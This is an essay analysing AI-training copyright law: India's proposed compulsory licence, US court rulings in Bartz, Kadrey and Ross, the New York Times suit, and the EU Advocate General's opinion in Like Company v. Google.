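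India's government has proposed something similar for AI. A committee set up by its industry department published the first part of a working paper in December 2025 under the title "One Nation, One License, One Payment". The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) records that the committee rejected both free mining exceptions, which technology companies favour, and voluntary licensing, which creators favour. The scheme would work like this:

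1. A developer could train on any copyrighted work that it had accessed lawfully. According to Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), owners would have no opt-out.
2. The developer would owe nothing until it commercialised its model, as AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface* explains. After that, it would pay a royalty linked to its revenue.
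3. A new central body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money. Creative First describes it as an agency run by a board of rights holders.
4. Owners would have to register their works to receive a share.

BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* adds that the royalties would be partly retrospective, so training early wouldn't exempt developers from paying.

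At a rate of 1%, a figure invented for illustration, a developer earning $500 million from its models would pay $5 million. If owners had registered a million works and shared the money equally, each work would earn $5. An unequal split would require measuring how much more a novel contributes to a model than a recipe does, and nobody has a good way to do that.

The scheme addresses two practical objections to licensing. One blanket licence would replace the millions of individual deals that Sag thinks impractical. A start-up with no revenue would pay nothing, which should ease the Electronic Frontier Foundation's worry that licensing would entrench large companies. Reddy (2026), in *Takshashila Policy Advisory*, describes levelling the playing field for start-ups as one of the committee's aims.

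India's proposed compulsory licence satisfies neither camp on principle. *Comments on the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, by the Indian policy group CUTS, argues that the state should respect an owner's decision to turn down a fair price. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* points out that in 2024 the commerce ministry thought commercial developers needed permission under existing law. The licence would cover an author's book even if she objected to AI on principle, and she would get no money unless she registered it.

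Critics who put innovation first also dislike the committee's single national licence. The Deccan Herald commentary *AI and copyright one licence many problems* called the approach heavy-handed and preferred a data-mining exception with an opt-out. The Delhi High Court also disagreed with the committee in a case about ChatGPT. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court held the view that developing language models would become unviable if training needed licences from many sources. That concern applies much more to individual permission than to a single national licence, whose burden would depend on the rate charged.

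The plan has stalled for now. Committee members expected the second part of the working paper within two months of the first, but it still hadn't appeared by October 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

A levy can also fall on outputs. In 2023 the Dutch copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposed that providers of generative AI pay a lump sum because their systems produce work that can replace human work. Collecting societies would put the money into social and cultural funds for human creators. Nobody would need to trace which book had influenced which answer, so the scheme would be much easier to run than individual royalties. The drawback is that grants might go to writers whose work no developer had copied, while Bartz might get nothing for the use of her novel.

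Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, argue for collective licensing, in which a society negotiates on behalf of many copyright owners. The Authors Guild favours a voluntary version, in which owners can still refuse. It wants Congress to clarify that authors who bargain together aren't breaking antitrust law, since thousands of sellers agreeing on a price can look like a cartel.

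### The Copyright Office's middle position

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. It considered non-commercial research or analysis likely to be fair if the outputs don't reproduce the works used in training. It considered fair use unlikely to cover copying expressive works from pirate sources to generate competing content when licences are reasonably available. It expected many cases to fall between these extremes.

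The US Copyright Office rejected the claim that training is inherently non-expressive, because language models learn how authors choose and arrange their words. But it thought that training would often be transformative, and that safeguards against infringing outputs would help a developer's fair use defence. Under this approach, what a model produces affects whether its training was fair use, but other factors still count.

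The Copyright Office took a sensible approach to lost licence fees. It thought unlicensed training should count against developers who can obtain licences that meet their needs, but that there is no working market to harm where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable. A developer might therefore need a licence from a large publisher but not from the untraceable author of an old forum post. The Office recommended letting voluntary licensing develop. If the market failed for some kinds of work, it suggested considering extended collective licensing, under which a collecting society can license the works of non-members unless they opt out.

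The Copyright Office released the report in a pre-publication version and promised a final one soon, with no substantive changes expected. The next day the White House dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, who challenged her removal in court. Five months later the Copyright Alliance was still citing the pre-publication version. The report doesn't bind judges, though the News/Media Alliance praised its "careful and nuanced analysis".

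Under case-by-case judgment, a developer may not learn whether its training was lawful until years after paying for it, and few authors can afford to find out. Google still once accepted this approach. The Copyright Alliance quotes its 2023 submission to the Copyright Office, which said the question should go first to courts "informed with the facts of specific cases". By June 2026, Google was describing training on public web data simply as "legally protected".

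### Finding out what developers copied

An author who doesn't know that a developer used her book can't ask for payment or sue over its use in training. Rights holders therefore want developers to disclose their training data. The Copyright Alliance wants publicly searchable records, with some allowance for confidentiality. In its comments to the White House, it limited this demand to works that the developer neither owned nor licensed.

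An output-only rule would remove most, but not all, of the copyright reason for listing the works used to train a model, since a lawful input needs no licence. Under US law, someone who writes a similar passage independently hasn't infringed, so an author who sues over an output must show that it was copied from her work. The list could help her prove that her work was in the training data. Google's own test for outputs is also easier to apply when people know what went into the model.

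Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether they include copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. It needn't list individual works, so Bartz could learn that a developer had trained on copyrighted books without learning whether hers was among them.

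Several proposals in Congress would go further, and the Authors Guild's *Artificial Intelligence* lists those that it supports:

- The TRAIN Act would let an owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work get a subpoena for the training records. If the developer didn't comply, a court could presume that it had copied the work.
- The CLEAR Act would make developers notify the Copyright Office about the copyrighted works they had trained on before they released a model.
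- The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue over the use of their works or personal data without prior consent.
- The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, Senator Marsha Blackburn's broader package, would rule out fair use as a defence for unauthorised training.

Blackburn's proposal would replace case-by-case judgment with a flat rule, which is hard to reconcile with the Copyright Alliance's advice that Congress should leave copyright law alone. If Congress does not pass these bills before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

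Developers have a serious practical objection to listing every work. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes or records something, so no complete register exists. One web page may contain an article, a photograph, an advert and fifty comments, each with a different owner, and the page often doesn't name them. A developer that trained on billions of pages couldn't produce an accurate list of works and owners at any reasonable cost.

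A developer could publish much of what an author needs without a complete inventory of copyrighted works. A crawler has to know a page's address to fetch it, so a developer that keeps its records could let people search by website. Books would be easier to look up because they have titles and authors. In 2023 The Atlantic published a searchable database of pirated books that developers had used for training, and the Guild responded with a checklist for authors who found their work in it. The objection is strong against a law that demands a complete inventory, but much weaker against one that lets Bartz search for *The Lost Night*.

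## How US courts have ruled on training

Google's paper calls training on publicly available web data "legally protected". US judges have given that claim some support, but less than the wording suggests. In June 2025 two trial judges in California excused the training of large language models by Anthropic and Meta. In September 2026 a federal appeals court refused to excuse the training of a legal search tool. Anthropic and Meta had copied books, many from pirate libraries, and the search company had copied editorial notes from a paid database, so none of the three cases was about ordinary web pages.

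The table shows which side each fair use factor favoured. Anthropic has two rows because the judge treated its training copies and its pirated library differently.

| Case | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount copied | Effect on the market | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, training copies | Developer | Authors | Developer | Developer | Yes |
| Bartz v. Anthropic, pirated library | Authors | Authors | Authors | Authors | No |
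| Kadrey v. Meta | Developer | Authors | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence | Yes |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (appeal) | Publisher | Developer, slightly | Publisher | Publisher | No |

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Judge William Alsup ruled on Andrea Bartz's case against Anthropic in San Francisco on 23 June 2025. Anthropic wanted him to treat downloading pirated books as a step towards training, so that a good reason for training would also excuse the downloads. He instead considered what the company had used each set of copies for.

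Judge Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared the models to readers who hope to become writers. Anthropic had copied whole books, but he accepted that a model needs a great deal of text, and no user had received text from the authors' books. The authors warned that the models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competitors, and that copyright doesn't protect authors from them. He also rejected their claim to lost licence fees because he thought copyright law gave them no right to a market in training licences.

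The authors won the second factor, the nature of the work. Alsup accepted that Anthropic had wanted their books partly because they were well written. The finding counts against Google's claim that developers use books only to model "the characteristics of language", though it didn't change the result.

Alsup also ruled, on narrower grounds, that scanning the printed books was fair use. Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought, and the company didn't share the scans with anyone else.

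Alsup treated the pirated library differently, finding that every fair use factor weighed against Anthropic. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and kept them even after deciding not to train on some of them. Alsup also doubted that any developer could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it. Buying the book later, as Anthropic did with *The Lost Night*, wouldn't undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

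Alsup's ruling is probably the most helpful one Google has. A page its owner has put online for everyone to read is more like a purchased book than a pirated one, so his reasoning should cover a good deal of ordinary web crawling. But the case didn't raise the question of websites whose owners had opted out. Alsup also said the authors would have had a different case if Claude had given its users infringing text.

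### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup left the piracy claims for a trial in December 2025 and allowed the authors to bring them on behalf of other copyright owners. US law sets damages of between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work in most cases, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement. For the 482,460 works on the settlement list, that comes to between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims.

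Alsup has since retired. His successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. The payment is about $3,000 per work before lawyers' fees and other costs. Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027.

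Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that owners filed claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list, whereas participation in class actions is often below 10%. Those who claimed receive everything left after fees and expenses.

The settlement covered fewer than half a million works, out of seven million downloads, partly because many files were duplicates. It was also limited to books that had a standard identifying number and whose owners had registered the copyright in time. An author who hadn't registered gets nothing from it, even if Anthropic downloaded her book from the same pirate library as Bartz's.

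The $3,000 was for pirating a book, not for training on it, since the authors had already lost on training. Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that represented them, describes the core issue in *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic* as the downloading and use of books from pirate libraries. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that had bought and scanned every book would have owed nothing.

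The settlement also ended any chance of an appeal. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the case closed without setting a precedent. Other judges may find Alsup's rulings on training or piracy persuasive, but they don't have to follow them.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in the same federal district. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had approached publishers about licences, then given up and downloaded books from pirate libraries, including Library Genesis.

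Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative. He found that the second fair use factor favored the authors, because their books were expressive, and that the third favored Meta, because copying whole books was reasonable for training. He decided the case on market harm.

The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but the evidence showed that it would produce no more than about 50 words from any of them, even when testers tried to extract more. They also claimed that they had lost licence fees for training, an argument Chhabria rejected as circular. He was much more interested in a third kind of harm, market dilution, in which AI-made works compete with an author's books without copying them. The authors had barely mentioned market dilution and had offered no useful evidence of it, so Meta won.

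Judge Vince Chhabria limited what Meta had won. He wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that developers would generally need to pay. Meta won because these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments". He hadn't certified the case as a class action, so his decision bound only the thirteen plaintiffs, and other authors could still sue with better evidence.

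The developers in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* won on training, although some press reports say the judges split on fair use. Chhabria was much more worried than Alsup about the danger to authors from competing AI-made books, but he was more lenient about piracy. He thought that Meta's downloads had to be judged in light of the training they were for, while Alsup treated the building of a library as a use in itself. A developer could therefore lose before Chhabria on evidence of harm to the market for authors' books, or before Alsup on evidence that it built a library from pirated copies.

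Chhabria left one piracy claim undecided. The authors said Meta had used torrents, a file-sharing method in which a computer may upload pieces of a file to strangers while still downloading the rest. If Meta uploaded pieces of their books this way, it also distributed them, and training is a weaker excuse for distributing pirated books than for copying them.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first appeals court to rule on AI training reached the opposite result from the two California judges, in a case about a very different product. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a paid legal research service. Judges' opinions are free for anyone to use, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival that would answer plain-language questions with passages from about ten million opinions.

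Ross needed examples of questions paired with good and bad answers. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the opinion she wrote for the Third Circuit, describes how it got them:

1. Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions.
2. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. To take an invented example, the headnote "A landlord who knows that a stair is broken must repair it or warn the tenants" could become "Must a landlord who knows that a stair is broken repair it or warn the tenants?"
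3. They graded each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great ones were most often those that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. Ross trained its system on the memos until it could recognise which passages answered which questions.

Ross's system showed customers only passages from judges' opinions. It generated no text of its own, and customers never saw a headnote. If copyright law applied only to outputs, Ross would have won easily.

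The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled against Ross in February 2025, finding that it had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes the ruling as the first US court decision on fair use and AI training data. The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, upheld it on 29 September 2026.

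Ross argued that its purpose differed from Westlaw's because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross only fed them to a machine. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the appeals court accepted this as "arguably" a slight difference, but focused on the finished product. Both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and the judges called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

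The Third Circuit's method in *Ross* is more of a threat to developers than the result. Alsup and Chhabria treated training a model as a purpose of its own, whereas the Third Circuit asked what the trained system was for. A court that asked the same question about a company that trains on songs to sell a song generator could reach the same answer as in *Ross*. The question is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which may write a thriller for one user and correct another's spreadsheet. Bartz could say that writing a thriller shares her novel's purpose, but the developer could reasonably say that it copied her novel for both uses.

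Ross also relied on *Sega*, in which a games company copied a rival's code to make its own games work on the rival's console. The judges replied that Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions but used the headnotes because they were quicker, and that "ease is not a justification for copying". That reasoning could also hurt Google, which has told regulators that no particular work is necessary for training.

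The appeals court disagreed with Bibas about the amount copied. He had decided this factor in Ross's favor because the public never received any headnotes, reasoning that is close to Google's view of outputs. On appeal, Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. But the judges decided that Ross had taken more than it needed, and they regarded each headnote as a complete work.

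Bibas had found two kinds of market harm, because Ross meant to replace Westlaw and also damaged a potential market for AI training data. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), he held that it didn't matter whether Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". Alsup and Chhabria both rejected that second kind of harm a few months later. According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit gave Thomson Reuters this factor because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. That was reason enough to rule against Ross, whose executives hoped to take Westlaw's customers and had won over some law firms. The same reasoning would be much less help to a novelist seeking a licence fee from the maker of a chatbot that doesn't replace her book.

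Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", meaning it created no new expression. The difference could help either side. A model that writes something new has a better claim to be transformative than a search tool, but it can also produce works that compete with those it was trained on. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the ruling's reach in other AI cases almost immediately.

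Two groups read the decision very differently. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) states the Copyright Alliance's view in its title. That worry is partly justified, because the court's reasoning about the purpose of the use doesn't depend on what kind of model a company builds. But the facts were very bad for the developer. Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and the court noted that people connected with the company had tried to get into Westlaw under false pretences.

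The Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, objects to the decision. The full title of its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court got "merger" wrong and did "a disservice to fair use". Merger is the rule that copyright doesn't protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it. There are few short, accurate ways to state that a landlord must fix a broken stair, so protecting one of them comes close to giving somebody ownership of that legal rule. This is a serious objection to protecting headnotes, but it would be little help to a company that trained on *The Lost Night*, because there are many ways to write a thriller about a group of friends and an old death.

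Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

### The New York Times case and the Justice Department

The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft comes closest to testing Google's claim about the open web. The Times sued in New York in December 2023 over the use of millions of its articles. Federal judge Sidney Stein is handling the case together with similar claims from other newspapers and many authors. Much of the newspapers' material came from web pages, so it is closer to Google's "publicly available web data" than the material in the three decided cases. The Times also alleges that ChatGPT reproduced its articles nearly word for word, so the case is about outputs as well as training.

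In early September 2026 the federal government took OpenAI's side, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). The Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views in a case between other parties. It argued that training is fair use because the practice is new and transformative. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the department warned in the 20-page document that "paid licensing" would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage". The department also thought that a ruling against OpenAI could threaten national security and hurt smaller publishers, according to *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

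The transformative use argument is legal, and Judges Alsup and Chhabria had both accepted a version of it. The other arguments are mostly about policy. Courts may consider the public benefit of a use, but none of the four fair use factors concerns whether American companies will beat foreign ones. The concern for smaller publishers is presumably that developers would sign deals only with the largest ones. That could well happen, but small publishers would also get no licence fees if OpenAI won.

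It is also unclear how far the statement represented the whole government. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it had surprised key agencies. The US Copyright Office had concluded the year before that some training would be fair use and some wouldn't.

Ross quickly pointed the Third Circuit to the statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that it didn't support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against Ross later that month. It didn't have to consider the government's view of chatbots, so the ruling doesn't mean that the judges rejected it. They weren't much impressed by the technology's novelty, though. Montgomery-Reeves observed that new technology is often at the forefront of copyright cases and called this one "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

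Outside groups sent Judge Stein further briefs that autumn, including one from the Copyright Alliance on licensing markets. The combined suits were still pending in November 2026. Stein must follow the Second Circuit's decisions, including those for Google's book scanning and against Texaco's photocopying. The Texaco decision could matter a great deal, because the court counted the publishers' lost licence fees against Texaco. OpenAI has signed licensing deals with news organisations. A court in New York may therefore find it harder than Alsup did to dismiss the market for licences, even if some of those deals don't pay for training.

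### The suits against Google

Google is a defendant in several of these disputes, so its account of the law is also its defence. In the oldest, a class action in the Northern District of California, authors and visual artists are suing over the works used to train Gemini and Imagen, Google's image generator. Alsup and Chhabria sat in the same district, but their rulings don't bind the judge in the Google case. She must follow *Sega*, so Google needs fair use or some other defence, and can't win simply by showing that its models' outputs differ from the works it copied.

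The publishers Hachette and Cengage asked to join the authors' case in January 2026, and in July publishers brought a separate suit over Gemini. Publishers may be harder to defeat than individual novelists because they have sales figures for thousands of titles and know what other companies have paid to license them. Chhabria found that kind of evidence missing in the case against Meta.

The independent musicians' suit could end without a ruling on fair use. Google's first argument was that YouTube's terms are broad enough to cover training. If they are, Google had the musicians' permission and wouldn't need a fair use defence. The court would have to decide whether training a music generator counts as part of the business that the terms describe. A win for Google on this point wouldn't cover songs uploaded without the musician's permission, because the uploader had no right to license them.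 It also wouldn't apply to Bartz's novel, because she never agreed to any terms with the companies that copied it.

The journalist John Carreyrou and several other writers sued Google and five other developers in December 2025, alleging that all six had trained on books from pirate libraries. The June paper doesn't discuss piracy, though Google may have to answer questions about it in court.

### Losing without an infringing output

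In two of these cases, the fair use defence failed even though no output infringed. Alsup rejected it for Anthropic's pirated library, and the company avoided a trial on liability only by settling. The Third Circuit rejected it for Ross, whose product showed customers only judges' opinions. The court did consider outputs, in that it looked at what Ross's product was for. But Google's test is whether an output "actually copies an existing work", and Ross would have passed it.

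Google could reconcile its proposal with *Ross* by treating the case as one about a company that copied a competitor's work to replace it. Piracy is a harder problem for the proposal, because the harm doesn't depend on AI. If Anthropic had downloaded *The Lost Night*, put it in the library and gone out of business before training anything, it would still have taken a book that was on sale without paying, and Bartz would have lost the price of a copy. Under a rule that covered only outputs, she would have no claim, even though a reader who downloaded the same file would have infringed her copyright.

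Chhabria's approach partly protects developers, since it treats the download as a step towards training and excuses both together. Lee's point that Congress didn't make a lawful copy a condition of fair use also helps them. But neither argument easily covers books that a company keeps without training on them. And if the purpose of a download excuses it, developers have little reason to buy books they can get for free, which would put the companies that paid at a disadvantage.

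The obvious solution is to require developers to get their copies lawfully, and Google said in an earlier post on training that they should. That rule is sensible, but it governs inputs, and it is harder to follow when crawling the open web than when buying books. The Washington Post found in 2023 that C4, a dataset Google researchers made from Common Crawl's web pages, included text from b-ok.org, a site known for pirated e-books. Anthropic and Meta used pirate libraries on purpose, so neither Alsup nor Chhabria had to decide what liability a developer has when its crawler accidentally collects a pirated novel along with a billion other publicly accessible pages.

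## How other countries treat training

In its paper, Google asks other countries to protect training through text-and-data-mining exceptions. In his August 2026 speech, Kent Walker praised the rules in Singapore, Japan and the EU and added that "the courts in India have just followed this approach as well". He is right that the first three let companies train commercial models without paying. But only the EU gives rights holders a general right to opt out, and India hasn't enacted a mining exception. The EU and Singapore also regulate inputs, by requiring developers to have lawful access to the material they copy.

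### The EU's exception

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires every member state to allow copying for text and data mining. Under certain conditions, anyone can rely on this exception, including a company that plans to sell the result.

The developer must have lawful access to the work. Buying and scanning a copy of *The Lost Night* should meet this condition, but downloading the novel from Library Genesis shouldn't. The developer may keep its copies only as long as the mining requires, so a permanent library like Anthropic's would be hard to justify.

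The exception also doesn't apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the work. For material on the open web, the reservation should be machine-readable. The directive's preamble accepts other methods elsewhere, so a sentence on the copyright page of a printed novel may be enough. Once a work is reserved, a commercial developer needs a licence. A separate exception, Article 3, covers universities, museums and similar bodies doing scientific research, and rights holders can't opt out of it.

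The EU adopted these rules more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Rights holders can therefore argue that legislators meant to allow research such as counting words in newspapers, not copying to train AI that writes its own news summaries.

### The first AI case at the EU's highest court

The EU's Court of Justice hasn't yet ruled on that argument. But on 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the Advocates General who advise its judges, gave his opinion in *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the court.

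Like Company runs Hungarian websites that are free to read and earn money from advertising. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the article at the centre of the dispute. In July 2023 one of the sites reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When somebody later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, for a summary, it described a special pool, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and critics who worried that the dolphins wouldn't adapt. None of this was in the article. Gemini also gave the pool's volume as 1,000 cubic metres, although a pool of that size would hold 1,875.

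Like Company relies on an EU right, related to copyright, that lets press publishers control how internet services use their publications online. It doesn't claim copyright in its articles. The company alleged that Google trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in answers. A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

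### Szpunar's reasoning on training

Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training because they were hypothetical. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release in Spanish, gives his two reasons: there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, so the right that Like Company relied on wouldn't cover it anyway. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had already called the case "factually murky" and urged the court to be cautious.

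Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discussed training anyway, warning that some of his views were provisional, and concluded that it involves reproduction. Google had argued, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, that Gemini doesn't store copies of articles but breaks its training data into tokens and generates new text from probabilities. That argument concerns the finished model, but EU law gives owners control over "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction", in whole or in part, which easily covers the files that a developer saves before training starts. Courts in Munich and London have disagreed on whether a finished model contains copies.

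He then considered whether the mining exception excuses this copying. The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. Training fits this definition reasonably well, since a model's weights record patterns in language. Like Company objected that training caused it economic harm and wasn't scientific research, but the second objection is weak because Article 4 doesn't require a research purpose.

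The more serious objection is economic. Under EU law, copyright exceptions must pass a "three-step test" from international treaties. They must apply only in special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. If rights holders normally exploit their work by selling training licences, an exception that allows free training seems to conflict with that exploitation.

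Szpunar thought the exception passed anyway. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists the economic claims Szpunar made. He accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But he also thought that individual licences would carry considerable transaction costs, and that copyright doesn't protect anyone against competition as such.

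Szpunar's argument is more candid than the one that succeeded in California. He accepted that owners lose money and still thought the law allowed training, whereas Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees as a harm. His argument is also easier to defend in Europe, where an owner who wants to be paid can opt out and try to negotiate, which an American author can't do if training is fair use.

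*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026, in German) summarises Szpunar's conditions for training. Developers may not scrape obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get round technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, and Szpunar accepted both robots.txt and Google's own Google-Extended control as valid ways to opt out. A refusal in a website's terms of use could also count, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

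The word "obviously" suggests that a developer would lose the exception for crawling a well-known pirate library, but perhaps not for accidentally collecting one stolen book from an ordinary-looking page. US courts haven't had to make that distinction yet.

Szpunar pointed to the EU's AI Act as a way for owners to check whether a developer has respected their opt-out. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. Like the summaries that California requires, these may not reveal whether a developer copied a particular article.

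### Training outside Europe

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law generally governs the copying that happens there. If Google copies a Hungarian article onto servers in Oregon and trains on it there, EU copyright may not apply to the training. Szpunar addressed this problem before the mining exception, which makes sense because if EU copyright stops at the border, a publisher's opt-out has no copyright force beyond it.

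The AI Act tries to close the gap by regulation. It requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright opt-outs, and its preamble says this should apply wherever they train the models. A regulator could act against a company that ignored the requirement, but a Hungarian publisher wouldn't necessarily gain a copyright claim over copies made in Oregon.

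The principle of territoriality is less of a problem for a chatbot's answers, because the company delivers them to readers in Europe. Szpunar concluded that the EU could apply its press publishers' right to those answers without breaching that principle.

### When a chatbot's answer infringes

Szpunar wanted the judges to focus on grounding, which, unlike training, is an online use of a press publication. But the publishers' right exists to protect their investment in producing an article, and it covers only how the article expresses the news, not the facts. Gemini may therefore tell its users facts from an article, such as that a singer wants dolphins in Lake Balaton.

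According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he thought a chatbot could infringe the publisher's reproduction right in either of two situations:

- It reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall or a technical block on scraping.
- Its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to open the original.

If a chatbot systematically gives such answers when users ask about an article, its provider normally also infringes the separate right to make the article available to the public.

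Paraphrasing doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, as Rijo notes. A chatbot could change most of the words in a feature article but keep so much of its structure and revealing detail that nobody would click through to the original. Judges will find this standard harder to apply than a test for verbatim copying, because two people can easily disagree about whether a summary has made an article unnecessary, especially if one of them wanted only a single fact, such as the score of a game.

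Like Company's own example probably fails, since Szpunar thought Gemini's answer didn't appear to meet his test. The answer shared the article's subject, but much of the rest was invented. Invented details, such as a swimming pool, can't have come from Like Company's article, and the remedy for false statements lies outside copyright, even if it seems odd for Google to benefit from its chatbot's mistakes.

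### How far Szpunar agrees with Google

The EU court adviser's opinion gives Google most of what it wants on training. A developer may copy public pages without asking first, the law leaves facts free to use, and the hardest questions concern particular outputs. Google's spokesperson, quoted in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Kitson, 2026), welcomed the view that "EU law permits AI training on publicly available information".

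That description leaves out Szpunar's conditions. He would not excuse training on an openly posted article whose owner had opted out, or on a novel from an obvious pirate site, even if the model never repeated a sentence of either. His test for grounding also depends partly on inputs, because a chatbot that gets past a paywall may infringe even if it gives the user only facts.

He also rejected two arguments that would help Google with chatbot answers. The first was that a publisher who leaves an article open to everyone has implicitly agreed to let chatbots use it. The second, which Google made to the European Commission in July, was that users should be responsible for infringing uses of a general-purpose tool. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them. This seems the better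 rule for grounding, where the chatbot chooses which articles to fetch and how much of each to repeat. The rule may not hurt Google much in this case, because Szpunar thought the company seemed to have taken appropriate measures.

Publishers are more worried about their dependence on Google's search engine. Szpunar wrote that his approach would leave them in "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel, a competition-law scholar, points out that Szpunar undermined this claim a few paragraphs earlier by observing that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, Gemini. A publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results, and Gemini can usually find the same news elsewhere. Schrepel also counts 34 points in the opinion that rest on claims about the market, 18 of them without a source.

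His criticism is persuasive about grounding. It has less force for training, which a publisher can refuse through Google-Extended without leaving Google Search.

The opinion doesn't bind the judges, but they usually follow such advice, according to *Google's Gemini AI may violate copyright laws, EU court adviser says*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They had not ruled by early December 2026. If they follow Szpunar, they will decline to answer the training questions, and the part of his opinion that Google likes best will remain one adviser's provisional view. A judgment on chatbot answers would bind the Budapest court and other national courts that face the same issue.

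### Japan

Japan's exception is closer than the EU's to Google's theory of non-expressive use. Under Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, anyone may use a work as far as necessary if the purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or to let someone else enjoy them. A person who reads *The Lost Night* for the plot is enjoying it in this sense, but a developer that converts the novel into tokens to analyse language isn't. The article names data analysis as an example, and commercial developers can rely on the exception.

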